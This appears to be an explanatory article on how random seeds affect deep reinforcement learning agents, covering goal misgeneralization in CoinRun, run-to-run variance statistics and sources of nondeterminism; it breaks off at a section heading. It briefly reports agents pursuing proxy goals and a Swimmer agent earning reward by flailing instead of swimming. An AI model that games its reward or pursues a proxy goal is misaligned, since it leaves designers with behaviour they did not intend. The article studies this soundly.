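# Random seeds and out-of-distribution behavior in deep reinforcement learning agents

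## What a random seed does, and what it means for an agent to learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network converts the agent's observations into actions using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Chance enters training at many points, and a single number, the random seed, determines the outcomes. Running the same code with the same settings and reward but different seeds will generally produce different agents.

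Sometimes the difference shows in the score. But two agents may also do equally well on everything they met in training, then head for different things when the environment changes.

### The training loop

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, describes training as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the world, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the new situation. An episode is one play-through, from a starting position to an end such as success, death or a time limit. The total reward the agent collects in an episode is called the return.

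Most algorithms discount rewards that come late. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. One example is CoinRun, a simple platform game often used to study wrong goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which touching a coin earns 10, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.999. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the game, puts the time an optimal player needs at 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level. A coin is then worth about 9.5 at step 50 and about 6.1 at step 500, so training favors agents that reach it quickly.

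An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to every action in every situation. For CoinRun, the policy is a network that takes in a 64-by-64-pixel color image and outputs a probability for each of 15 actions. The program then draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Early in training the probabilities are nearly equal, but later the network puts most of the probability on a few sensible moves.

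Nearly all the experiments on wrong goals train this network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much return the agent can still expect from its current state. After a stretch of play, the algorithm calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better the results were than the critic estimated. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because a single batch of experience is noisy, PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. It makes several passes over the batch in small random portions (minibatches), then collects new experience with the updated policy. Langosco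 and colleagues built the actor and critic on one shared image-processing network. Nothing in the images labels the coin as the source of the reward. The agent only receives a reward of 10 at a certain moment, and the critic and then the actor adjust to whatever image features coincided with it.

### What the seed sets

Computers produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed and generates a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence. The number itself is arbitrary. Seed 3 is no better than seed 4, and a small change to the order in which a program uses random numbers would give seed 3 a different effect.

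A seed's effect depends on where the program uses its random sequence. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists the usual places: the network's initial weights, the agent's actions during training, the minibatches for each update and, in some environments, what happens after an action. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) explains that an agent with unlucky initial weights or unlucky early actions may settle into a mediocre way of playing and never reach a high reward. The agent also generates its own training data, so a different action early on leads to different experience afterwards.

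Researchers use "a different seed" to mean different things. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), for example, uses each seed to control the initial weights, the minibatches and the randomness of evaluation. On its benchmarks with recorded data, every run learns from the same dataset, whereas each PPO agent learns from data it collects itself.

In games that generate their own levels, the word "seed" has a second use. A level is one generated instance of the game, such as one maze layout, and a level seed determines it completely. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, the lowest level seed and the number of levels fully specify which levels can occur. An experimenter can hold the set of training levels fixed while changing everything else, or let the levels vary too. Cobbe and colleagues did both in their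 CoinRun paper. In one experiment they generated new training levels for each of five runs, and in another they gave every run the same 500 levels. Differences between the sets of training levels can add to the spread between runs only in the first experiment, though in the second the order in which the agent meets the levels still depends on chance.

Two runs can differ even when every seed is fixed, because many operations on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks do not give exactly the same result each time. *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, last updated in October 2025, states that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases, across platforms, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor. One cause is that a GPU library may time several algorithms for the same operation and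 keep the fastest. Noise in the timing can lead it to choose a different algorithm on the next run, even on the same machine. Programmers can switch such behavior off, though this usually makes the program slower. Nagarajan and colleagues did so, gave each source of randomness its own seed, and confirmed that separate runs on the same hardware had identical weights at intervals throughout training. Most studies do not take these steps, so a seed reported in the literature usually identifies a run but does not make it exactly repeatable.

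### Unseen levels and changed environments

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun and Maze. In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left, dodges saws, enemies and chasms, and collects a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse searches for a single piece of cheese in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. The designers wanted to know whether agents learn a skill or memorize particular levels. Generated games make this easy to test because an agent can train on one set of levels and then play on others.

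Such a test uses new levels of the same kind. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a test that involves a distribution shift. In that second test, the new situations come from a different distribution than the training situations and are called out-of-distribution. The first test measures how far an agent has overfitted to its training levels, and training on more levels largely fixes this. In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they scored as well on new levels as on old ones. Under a distribution shift, more levels of the old kind may not help. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, a hundred thousand levels provide no more information about coins in other places than one level does.

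By default, Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. That was ten times as many levels as Procgen agents had needed to close the ordinary gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. They then moved the coin and tested the agents.

### Intended goals, proxy goals and two ways to fail

The intended goal in CoinRun is to collect the coin, and the reward matches that goal because the agent receives it if and only if it touches the coin. But an agent that travels to the right-hand end of the level earns the same reward in training, since the coin is always there. Going to the end is a proxy goal, which is a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to much the same behavior during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, their agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

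Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a proxy goal. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently. A CoinRun agent that falls into a chasm or gets stuck behind a crate has failed in this way, whatever goal it was pursuing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the view normal but supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed the partner around every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly, scoring lower than an agent that did nothing would have.

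An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is well written. *Reward misspecification* is a separate problem, in which the reward favors something the designer did not want and an agent that exploits it scores highly. Langosco and colleagues point out that under goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to draw the same distinction and adds that both problems can occur together.

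Only some levels can reveal that an agent has learned a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of level, using a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin C. The paper describes a distribution shift in which the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β afterwards, and the dangerous case has α near zero and β near one. In CoinRun, a level is non-distinguishing if the coin is at the right-hand end and distinguishing if the coin is on a ledge away from the shortest route. A randomly placed coin will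 sometimes lie in the path of an agent that ignores it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

In all these definitions, "goal" describes behavior. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with an agent's behavior if the agent performs well at the corresponding task, and they state that the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separately develops the idea of *internally represented goals*, which can only be established with evidence from inside the network. Under the behavioral definition, the same behavior can fit more than one goal. For example, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit an agent's behavior on an ordinary CoinRun level equally well, and only a further test can distinguish them.

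Langosco and colleagues also tried to make "competent" precise. They compared how probable an agent's path is under two explanations. In the first, the agent pursues some reward function. In the second, it follows a fixed rule that maps what lies in front of it to a move. Each probability is averaged over many candidate reward functions or rules. They classified a case as goal misgeneralization if the test reward was low and the path was more probable under the first explanation. On paths that they constructed by hand in a small grid, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that a path toward the wrong cell was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that imitated a capability failure. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, as they acknowledge, so in the games themselves they counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the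 coin.

Shah and colleagues add a condition that matters in borderline cases: the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training would get it to do so. Suppose a CoinRun network never learned to detect the coin. Its run to the far wall is goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is goal misgeneralization only if the network could quickly learn to collect coins, and otherwise it is a capability failure.

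### Spread in return and spread in goals

Runs that differ only in their random seed can earn different returns. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) call this performance variation and describe it as a significant and neglected problem for agents with identical configurations. Equally successful runs might also differ in what they pursue after a distribution shift, and Shah and colleagues give the basic reason to expect this. If two settings of the weights do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, then the biases of the learning method and random effects such as the initial weights determine which one training finds.

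Whether results vary across seeds and whether an agent has learned the wrong goal are separate questions. Ten CoinRun runs could all collect the coin in 98 percent of training levels, with nearly equal returns, yet five of the agents might chase a displaced coin while the other five run past it. If four of ten runs never learned to clear the saws, returns would differ widely, but every agent that can finish a level might still head for the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues report that the misdirected behavior in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so learning a wrong goal doesn't imply variation between seeds.

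Return at test time does not settle the second question either, because an agent that dies early and an agent that runs past the coin both earn zero. Researchers have to record where the agents go. A common measure is preference, the share of test episodes in which an agent reaches one object before another. It has to be calculated separately for each run, because an average of 50 percent over ten runs could come from ten agents that each go either way half the time, or from five that always choose the coin and five that never do.

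## How much returns vary when only the seed changes

Researchers usually compare reinforcement learning algorithms by training each one several times with different seeds and averaging the returns. In 2017 they often averaged fewer than five runs, and some averaged only the best runs from a larger set. Two papers from that year, with overlapping authors, examined how misleading these averages can be.

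### Two averages of five runs

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested two algorithms on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, and Hopper has a single leg. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns from a store of past experience. After tuning the settings, the researchers trained ten agents that differed only in the seed, split them at random into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves within each group.

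For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two average curves looked like they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing the groups, averaged over all of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper the difference was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). DDPG gave unstable results in both environments even with tuned settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the same HalfCheetah demonstration with identical t and p values, so the two papers appear to describe one set of runs and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

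All ten runs used the same code and settings, so the true difference between the two groups was zero and the statistically significant result was a false positive. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a well-behaved test at the 5 percent level would find a significant difference in roughly six of them. The experiment shows that seeds alone can produce a gap this large, but not how often they do. That possibility is still a serious problem for anyone reading a paper that compares one five-run average for the new method with one for the old. Seed variation also leaves room for abuse, and Islam and colleagues noted that several known codebases included code that searches for the best random seed.

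Henderson and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of five-run averages with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and records how much the average varies. PPO's mean return on HalfCheetah was 3,043, with a 95 percent interval from 1,920 to 4,165. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, ACKTR beat DDPG by about 44 percent on average, but the interval for that difference ran from −81 to +112 percent, so five runs of each algorithm were too few to tell which was better.

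In one of their cases, Swimmer, a jointed body should propel itself through a fluid, but an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises and levels off as if it had learned to swim. They discovered the failure by watching videos of the agents.

### Spread within one trained agent

The comparisons above use one number per run, but a trained agent's return varies each time it plays. Clary and colleagues measured this variation on five Atari games. They trained agents with A2C, ACKTR and PPO, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, then recorded each trained agent's scores over 100 plays. They used versions of the games without the randomly repeated actions that researchers often add, so the variation probably came mainly from the agent's own sampling of actions.

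In one combination, all ten agents had nearly the same wide distribution of scores. A researcher who played only a few games with each would have seen ten different averages and attributed the differences to the seeds. In Q\*bert, each A2C agent's scores clustered in two ranges, and the overall mean of 2,425 fell between them, where scores were rarest. ACKTR and PPO agents didn't show two peaks in Q\*bert, so the game alone can't explain them. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten agents, which means that some seeds had produced better players than others. A pooled histogram can't distinguish this pattern from the one in Q\*bert.

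In Breakout, scores covered almost the whole range available on the first level, but the mean was 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2. If that standard error was calculated over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game was about 100 points. It also understates the uncertainty about the algorithm's average performance, because the 1,000 games were played by agents from only ten training runs. Playing more games takes little compute and measures each agent more precisely, but a better estimate of how an agent trained with a new seed will perform requires more training runs.

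Picking the best agent out of ten adds a bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. An agent whose scores vary more is also more likely to rank first by chance. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores for each seed and correcting for the selection when choosing the best agent.

### A hundred runs per task

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents per algorithm on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. The two algorithms were PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and encourages the policy to keep its actions varied. Eleven tasks came from a widely used set that includes HalfCheetah and Hopper and is built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. The other 48 came from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps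 and each SAC run 1 million. All runs of an algorithm used the same settings.

They measure performance as the average return over all episodes of a run, including the early ones, so an agent that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if both end up equally good.

The 100 results on a task formed one of three shapes: a rough bell curve, a single peak with a long tail on one side, or two separate peaks. In a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample is compatible with a normal distribution, only about 32 percent of these sets of 100 results showed no significant departure from normality at the 5 percent level. Even those may not be normally distributed, because 100 runs can fail to reveal a departure.

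The clearest two-peaked case is PPO on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30 percent of the runs failed, with performance near zero, while the others formed a separate group far above. No run was close to the average, so a plot of the mean return over training would show a curve rising to a middling level that none of the 100 agents followed. The authors suggest plotting every run and highlighting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance.

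To find out whether neural networks vary this much in general, Tanaka and Mahmood also trained networks on three supervised learning tasks, in which the network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, and detecting objects in larger ones, again with 100 runs each. The accuracy curves nearly coincided, though the test loss on the small photographs (a measure of error that also depends on the network's confidence) varied somewhat more. None of these networks collapsed. The widest spread in any supervised experiment was 5 percent on the scale explained below, and Tanaka and Mahmood use that figure as a rule of thumb for acceptable variation.

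### Uncertainty about the mean is not spread between runs

Papers on reinforcement learning often show an average with a shaded band, usually a standard error or a confidence interval. The band indicates how far the average of these runs may lie from the average of infinitely many runs, but many readers take it as the range in which a new run would fall. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the runs and n is their number, so it shrinks toward zero as n grows, even though individual runs differ as much as before.

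Suppose that 20 runs on a task with possible returns from 0 to 1,000 produce six failures, with returns of 0, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 20, and 14 successes, with returns of 700, 710, 720, 730, 740, 750 four times, 760, 770, 780, 790 and 800. The mean is 528 and the standard deviation is about 349. The standard error is 349/√20, or about 78, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 365 to 691, and none of the 20 returns falls inside it. With 2,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 8, but 30 percent of the agents would still be failures.

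The standard deviation is a poor measure of spread when results have two peaks. In the example, one standard deviation on either side of the mean covers 179 to 877, a range that excludes every failed run and extends past the best successful one. More generally, if a share p of the runs earns zero and the rest all earn the same return a, the mean is (1 − p)a and the standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)), so the band reaches zero only if p is at least one half. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in their pendulum-swingup results, where the band around the mean missed the 30 percent of PPO runs that had failed.

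They propose a measure based on percentiles instead, the min-max interpercentile range (IPR). To cover the central X percent of runs, it takes the percentiles 50 + X/2 and 50 − X/2 and divides their difference by the range of possible returns on the task. For the central 90 percent the formula is

min-max IPR-90 = (P₉₅ − P₅) / (M − m) × 100%,

where P₉₅ and P₅ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of performance, and M and m are the highest and lowest returns the task allows. In the example, the 5th percentile of 20 runs is the lowest value, 0, and the 95th is the second highest, 790. The result is (790 − 0)/(1,000 − 0), or 79 percent. (Software that interpolates between neighboring values gives 78.6.) Adding more runs in the same proportions would leave the figure almost unchanged, as it should for a measure of spread.

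The measure has weaknesses. The authors didn't know the theoretical limits for the MuJoCo tasks, so they used the lowest and highest returns from their own experiments. Including a better algorithm would therefore lower the percentages for all the others. They acknowledge that the choice of 90 percent is a compromise with no theoretical basis. With five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are little more than the worst and best runs. A tolerance interval widens the range when there are few runs, so that it covers a chosen share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. The authors consider it rigorous but harder to interpret.

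### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Many recent papers replace the mean with the interquartile mean, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularized. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a single outlier run from distorting a comparison between algorithms, and it uses more of the data than the median does. Tanaka and Mahmood describe its bootstrap confidence interval as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty.

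The results that the interquartile mean discards may be the important ones for someone who wants to know what the next seed will produce. In the invented example, it drops the five lowest and five highest of the 20 runs and averages the other ten. This gives 662, compared with an ordinary mean of 528, because five of the six failed runs are dropped. If only five runs had failed, the interquartile mean would not reflect any of the failures, even though they made up a quarter of the runs. With five seeds, it averages the middle three, so one run can fail completely without affecting it. Papers that report results over many tasks usually pool the runs from all of them before trimming, so the discarded quarter can include every run on the hardest task.

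Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the performance profile, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so failed runs remain visible. But with one curve per task and algorithm, a reader comparing two algorithms on 59 tasks would have to inspect 118 curves. Tanaka and Mahmood give this as their main reason for summarizing the spread in a single number.

### Which algorithms vary most

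Tanaka and Mahmood used their measure in three case studies, again with 100 runs per task. The first tested two ways of keeping the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. Layer normalization rescales the values within each layer, while the other method, which Bjorck and colleagues studied in 2022, rescales the output of the second-to-last layer. Both narrowed the spread of PPO's performance or raised its typical level, and combining them worked best. For SAC, they left the spread unchanged or increased it. The experiment kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might benefit from these methods after retuning.

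A narrower spread isn't always an improvement, because a change that makes every agent fail also narrows the spread. The authors therefore compared median performance as well as spread before and after each change. The same problem affected their second case study, which compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. The two TD-MPC algorithms learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to plan a few steps ahead. On 27 of the 48 Control Suite tasks, at least one of the four algorithms scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. The authors left these tasks out when averaging the spread.

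The third case study compared two algorithms for Atari games, DQN and Rainbow. DQN learns to estimate the value of each possible action, and Rainbow combines DQN with several improvements. The table gives the average results as a percentage of each task's range. For the first four algorithms, the medians cover all 48 tasks and the spreads cover the remaining 21. For DQN and Rainbow, both figures cover five games.

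| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median performance | Min-max IPR-90, whole run | Min-max IPR-90, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| DQN | 50 million | 23.2 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Rainbow | 50 million | 56.7 | 14.3 | 20.8 |

PPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments on wrong goals, has the widest spread. The last column shows that the spread grows toward the end of training for PPO, SAC, DQN and Rainbow. This answers the objection that the paper's definition of performance mainly measures how early runs begin to learn, because in that case the spread would shrink as the slow runs caught up.

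Algorithms that perform better don't always give more uniform results. Averaged over the five games, the 5th-percentile Rainbow run reached 48.8 percent and the 95th-percentile DQN run reached 28.4 percent, so almost any Rainbow agent is preferable to almost any DQN agent. Yet Rainbow runs differ from one another nearly as much as DQN runs do. TD-MPC performs well and has the smallest spread, but at 10 to 12 percent it is still at least twice as variable as the most variable supervised experiment. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even its 95th-percentile run stayed below 200. The algorithms were also trained for very different numbers of steps, from 500,000 to 10 million on the control tasks, so the comparison describes these setups more than the algorithms in general.

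### How fast the interval narrows

A hundred runs per task is more than most studies can manage. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how precisely fewer runs estimate the mean score. CRAX is a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of eight tasks. For different numbers of seeds, they calculated the 95 percent confidence interval for the final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean.

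Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the half-width was about 90 percent with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. A score of 100 from five seeds would therefore be uncertain by about 22 points in each direction. Seeds beyond five helped much less, and the authors settled on ten for their main results. The half-width varied widely between tasks. With two seeds, it was 382 percent on the task where a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground. With ten seeds, it was about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and about 30 percent on the hardest. In the main text, the authors report about 30 percent for the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds and attribute this to agents that occasionally fail to learn anything useful.

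Much of the early narrowing comes from the formula for the confidence interval. In a standard 95% t-based interval, the half-width is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of runs: about 9.0 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. The interval would shrink steeply even if returns continued to vary just as much between runs. Going from two seeds to five gives a far better estimate of the average return but doesn't make the agent more reliable.

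A narrow interval from three seeds can also occur by chance. On two of the tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found a narrower interval with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to produce similar returns and the next 17 did not. A reader could not have detected this from the three-seed result alone.

The failure rate on pendulum-swingup indicates how easily this happens. If 30 percent of runs fail, the chance that every run succeeds is 34 percent with three runs (0.7³), 17 percent with five, and about 3 percent with ten. Three or more runs fail in about 16 percent of groups of five. With returns like those in the invented example, a group of five with no failures would average about 750, and one with three failures about 306. Two teams that each trained five agents with identical code could publish those two averages. Islam and colleagues produced this kind of situation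 on HalfCheetah.

### Cases where the seed may matter less

Returns vary little across seeds for some agents that collect their own data. In five-run experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO on Hopper had a mean return of 2,965, with a bootstrap interval of less than 4 percent on either side. On walker-stand, where a two-legged body has to stand upright, Tanaka and Mahmood saw PPO agents reach returns from about 200 to 900, while the TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 agents differed very little. The variation therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, and a figure measured on one combination is a poor guide to another.

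Offline reinforcement learning agents learn from recorded data, so they might depend less on the seed, since an unlucky early action can't change their later experience. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four offline algorithms that learn to reach whatever target state the user specifies, using five seeds for every combination of settings. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, they compared how runs with different seeds ranked the recorded actions by advantage, which is how much better an action is than expected. The rank correlation between seeds, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.95 and 0.90 for two of the algorithms and about 0.75 for the other two.

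These figures are high, but the experiment's design favored agreement. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every run in a new phase from the same saved network. That network came from the best settings of the previous phase. Among the five runs with those settings, they chose the one whose success rate was closest to the interquartile mean. Later phases therefore never continued from an unlucky run, and after the first phase the seeds controlled only the minibatches and the choice of practice targets. Agreement about actions also doesn't guarantee equal success. On a task with several objects to manipulate, one algorithm ranked targets well but succeeded in at most 22 percent of attempts.

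Tests on physical robots take time, so checks on the seed have to be small. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to reach, slide, lift and place objects from about 3,000 recorded trajectories. A hand-written program produced the recordings, most of them successful, and the dataset was frozen before training. They used seed 123 throughout, repeated the agents that mattered most for their conclusions with seeds 122 and 124, and tested each agent on 12 attempts. This check can expose an agent that works only with one lucky seed, but it has little power to detect rarer failures. If 10 percent of seeds fail, a sample of three will contain no failures 73 percent of the time. With only 12 attempts, the measured success rate of an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time also has a standard error of about 12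 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate difference between seeds.

The agents in these offline studies could be more alike than agents trained online for reasons other than the shared dataset. In the robot study, the data already contain successful behavior, so no agent has to find the reward by exploring. Some of the algorithms also learn largely by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, which resembles the supervised tasks where Tanaka and Mahmood found little variation. Töpperwien and colleagues note that a fixed dataset keeps the collected experience constant in a comparison, while the networks' estimates and policies still change. Neither offline study trained the same agents online for comparison. Measuring how much of the spread comes from data collection requires an experiment that varies that source of randomness while holding the initial weights and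 the other sources fixed.

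## Where the randomness enters and how training amplifies it

Nagarajan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by training DQN agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into rows of bricks. The agents mostly take the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes take a random one, and they learn from minibatches drawn from a store of up to a million past steps. Each source of randomness had its own seed, so the researchers could vary one source and hold the others fixed.

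### One source at a time

The experiment compared six groups of five agents, with each agent trained for 20 million steps. In the deterministic group, all five runs were identical. Four other groups each changed one thing. One used the GPU's normal, slightly inconsistent arithmetic, and the other three used a different seed in each run for either the initial weights, the exploratory actions or the minibatches. The last group played a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, with different repeats in each run.

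During testing, the agents always took the highest-valued action. All groups except the last played from the same 100 starting positions, and the last faced 100 fixed sequences of repeats. Any difference in score within a group therefore came from the trained networks. The table gives the standard deviations across five runs, with percentages relative to the mean. "Best" is each run's highest score at any point in training.

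| What varied | Mean final score | Standard deviation, final | Relative, final | Relative, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% | 6% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% | 11% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% | 24% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% | 21% |
| Repeated actions in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% | 26% |

The five deterministic runs had identical learning curves, but the same program produced a different curve on a second machine with other hardware and software. On the GPU, rounding differences alone led to a 12 percent spread in the final scores.

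The table doesn't reliably rank the sources. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the variances for initial weights and exploratory actions, and found that those for initial weights and GPU arithmetic differed only at the lenient 10 percent level. If scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation measured on five runs has a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The interval is 28 to 136 points for initial weights and 13 to 61 for exploration. Minibatch sampling has the smallest effect on final scores but one of the larger effects on best scores, because one network briefly scored above 200.

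Each source of randomness may also not account for a fixed share of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar test on language models, with five models per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Two independent contributions of those sizes would combine to give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread, so removing one would barely have reduced it.

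*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained an agent that clicks through web pages on every combination of three separately collected data batches and eight training seeds. The training seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance, and the rest came from the data batch and an unexplained residual, so no seed was consistently good or bad across batches. A seed could still matter a lot with a particular batch, because each combination was run only once and the residual would include that effect. Studies that use a single seed for both a maze agent's initial weights and its training levels can't separate the effects of the two.

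In games that generate levels, test conditions add their own variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) distinguishes differences between runs, which call for more seeds, from differences between test maps, which call for more maps, and luck within test episodes, which calls for more evaluations.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested the seed's effect on PPO training in *GzDRL*, a training framework for the robot simulator Gazebo. Learning programs usually exchange messages with Gazebo between separate processes, so an action may take effect a variable number of physics steps late. GzDRL runs everything in one process and applies each action at the next physics step. The researchers trained a simulated drone to hover, with five runs on one seed and five on different seeds, and kept the environment's own seed fixed throughout. The five same-seed runs had identical weights at every checkpoint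 and a final return of 18.43. With different seeds, the mean return was 18.08 and the standard deviation was 1.27, about 7 percent of the mean. Here the seed accounted for all of the variation, but the experiment doesn't show which of the seed's effects mattered.

### The loop through the agent's own data

Rounding errors matter because they alter the agent's network, which determines what data the agent will learn from next. The errors are far too small to affect a game of Breakout directly.

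Two runs that differ only in GPU rounding start with the same weights, but after the first updates the weights differ in some late decimal place. The agents can keep choosing the same actions for tens of thousands of steps, because the same action has the highest estimated value in both runs. Then they reach a position where two actions have almost equal estimates, and each agent picks a different one. The ball takes a different path, and the two stores of past experience begin to diverge. The minibatch generator still selects the same entry numbers in both runs, but the entries now contain different moments of play. The next updates therefore differ by much more than a rounding error, which changes more actions and so more of the data.

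Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. In all five groups where a source of randomness varied, the scores were close together early on and spread out as training continued. Some sources separate the runs sooner than others. Differences in exploration do so almost immediately, because a DQN agent's first actions are nearly all random. Once two agents are in different positions, sharing an exploration seed does little to keep their runs similar, since the same random move at the same moment has different consequences.

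PPO discards its data after a few passes, so a changed policy affects the whole next batch. The updates are also noisy. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the update directions that PPO and TRPO calculate from about 2,000 steps of play, a typical batch size at the time, with a direction calculated from ten million steps. On a simulated humanoid, the two were poorly correlated, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The agents still improved, but two runs that start from the same weights and collect different batches can move in quite different directions.

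Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has no such loop. A network that misclassifies one photograph still gets the same photographs afterwards. Their order may vary between runs, but every run has the same useful examples to learn from. This fits the narrow spread that Tanaka and Mahmood found in supervised learning. It also fits the offline agents of Töpperwien and colleagues, whose success rates had an average variance between seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043, depending on the task, or a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points. But both settings differ from online training in more than the fixed dataset.

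### Runs that fail early and never recover

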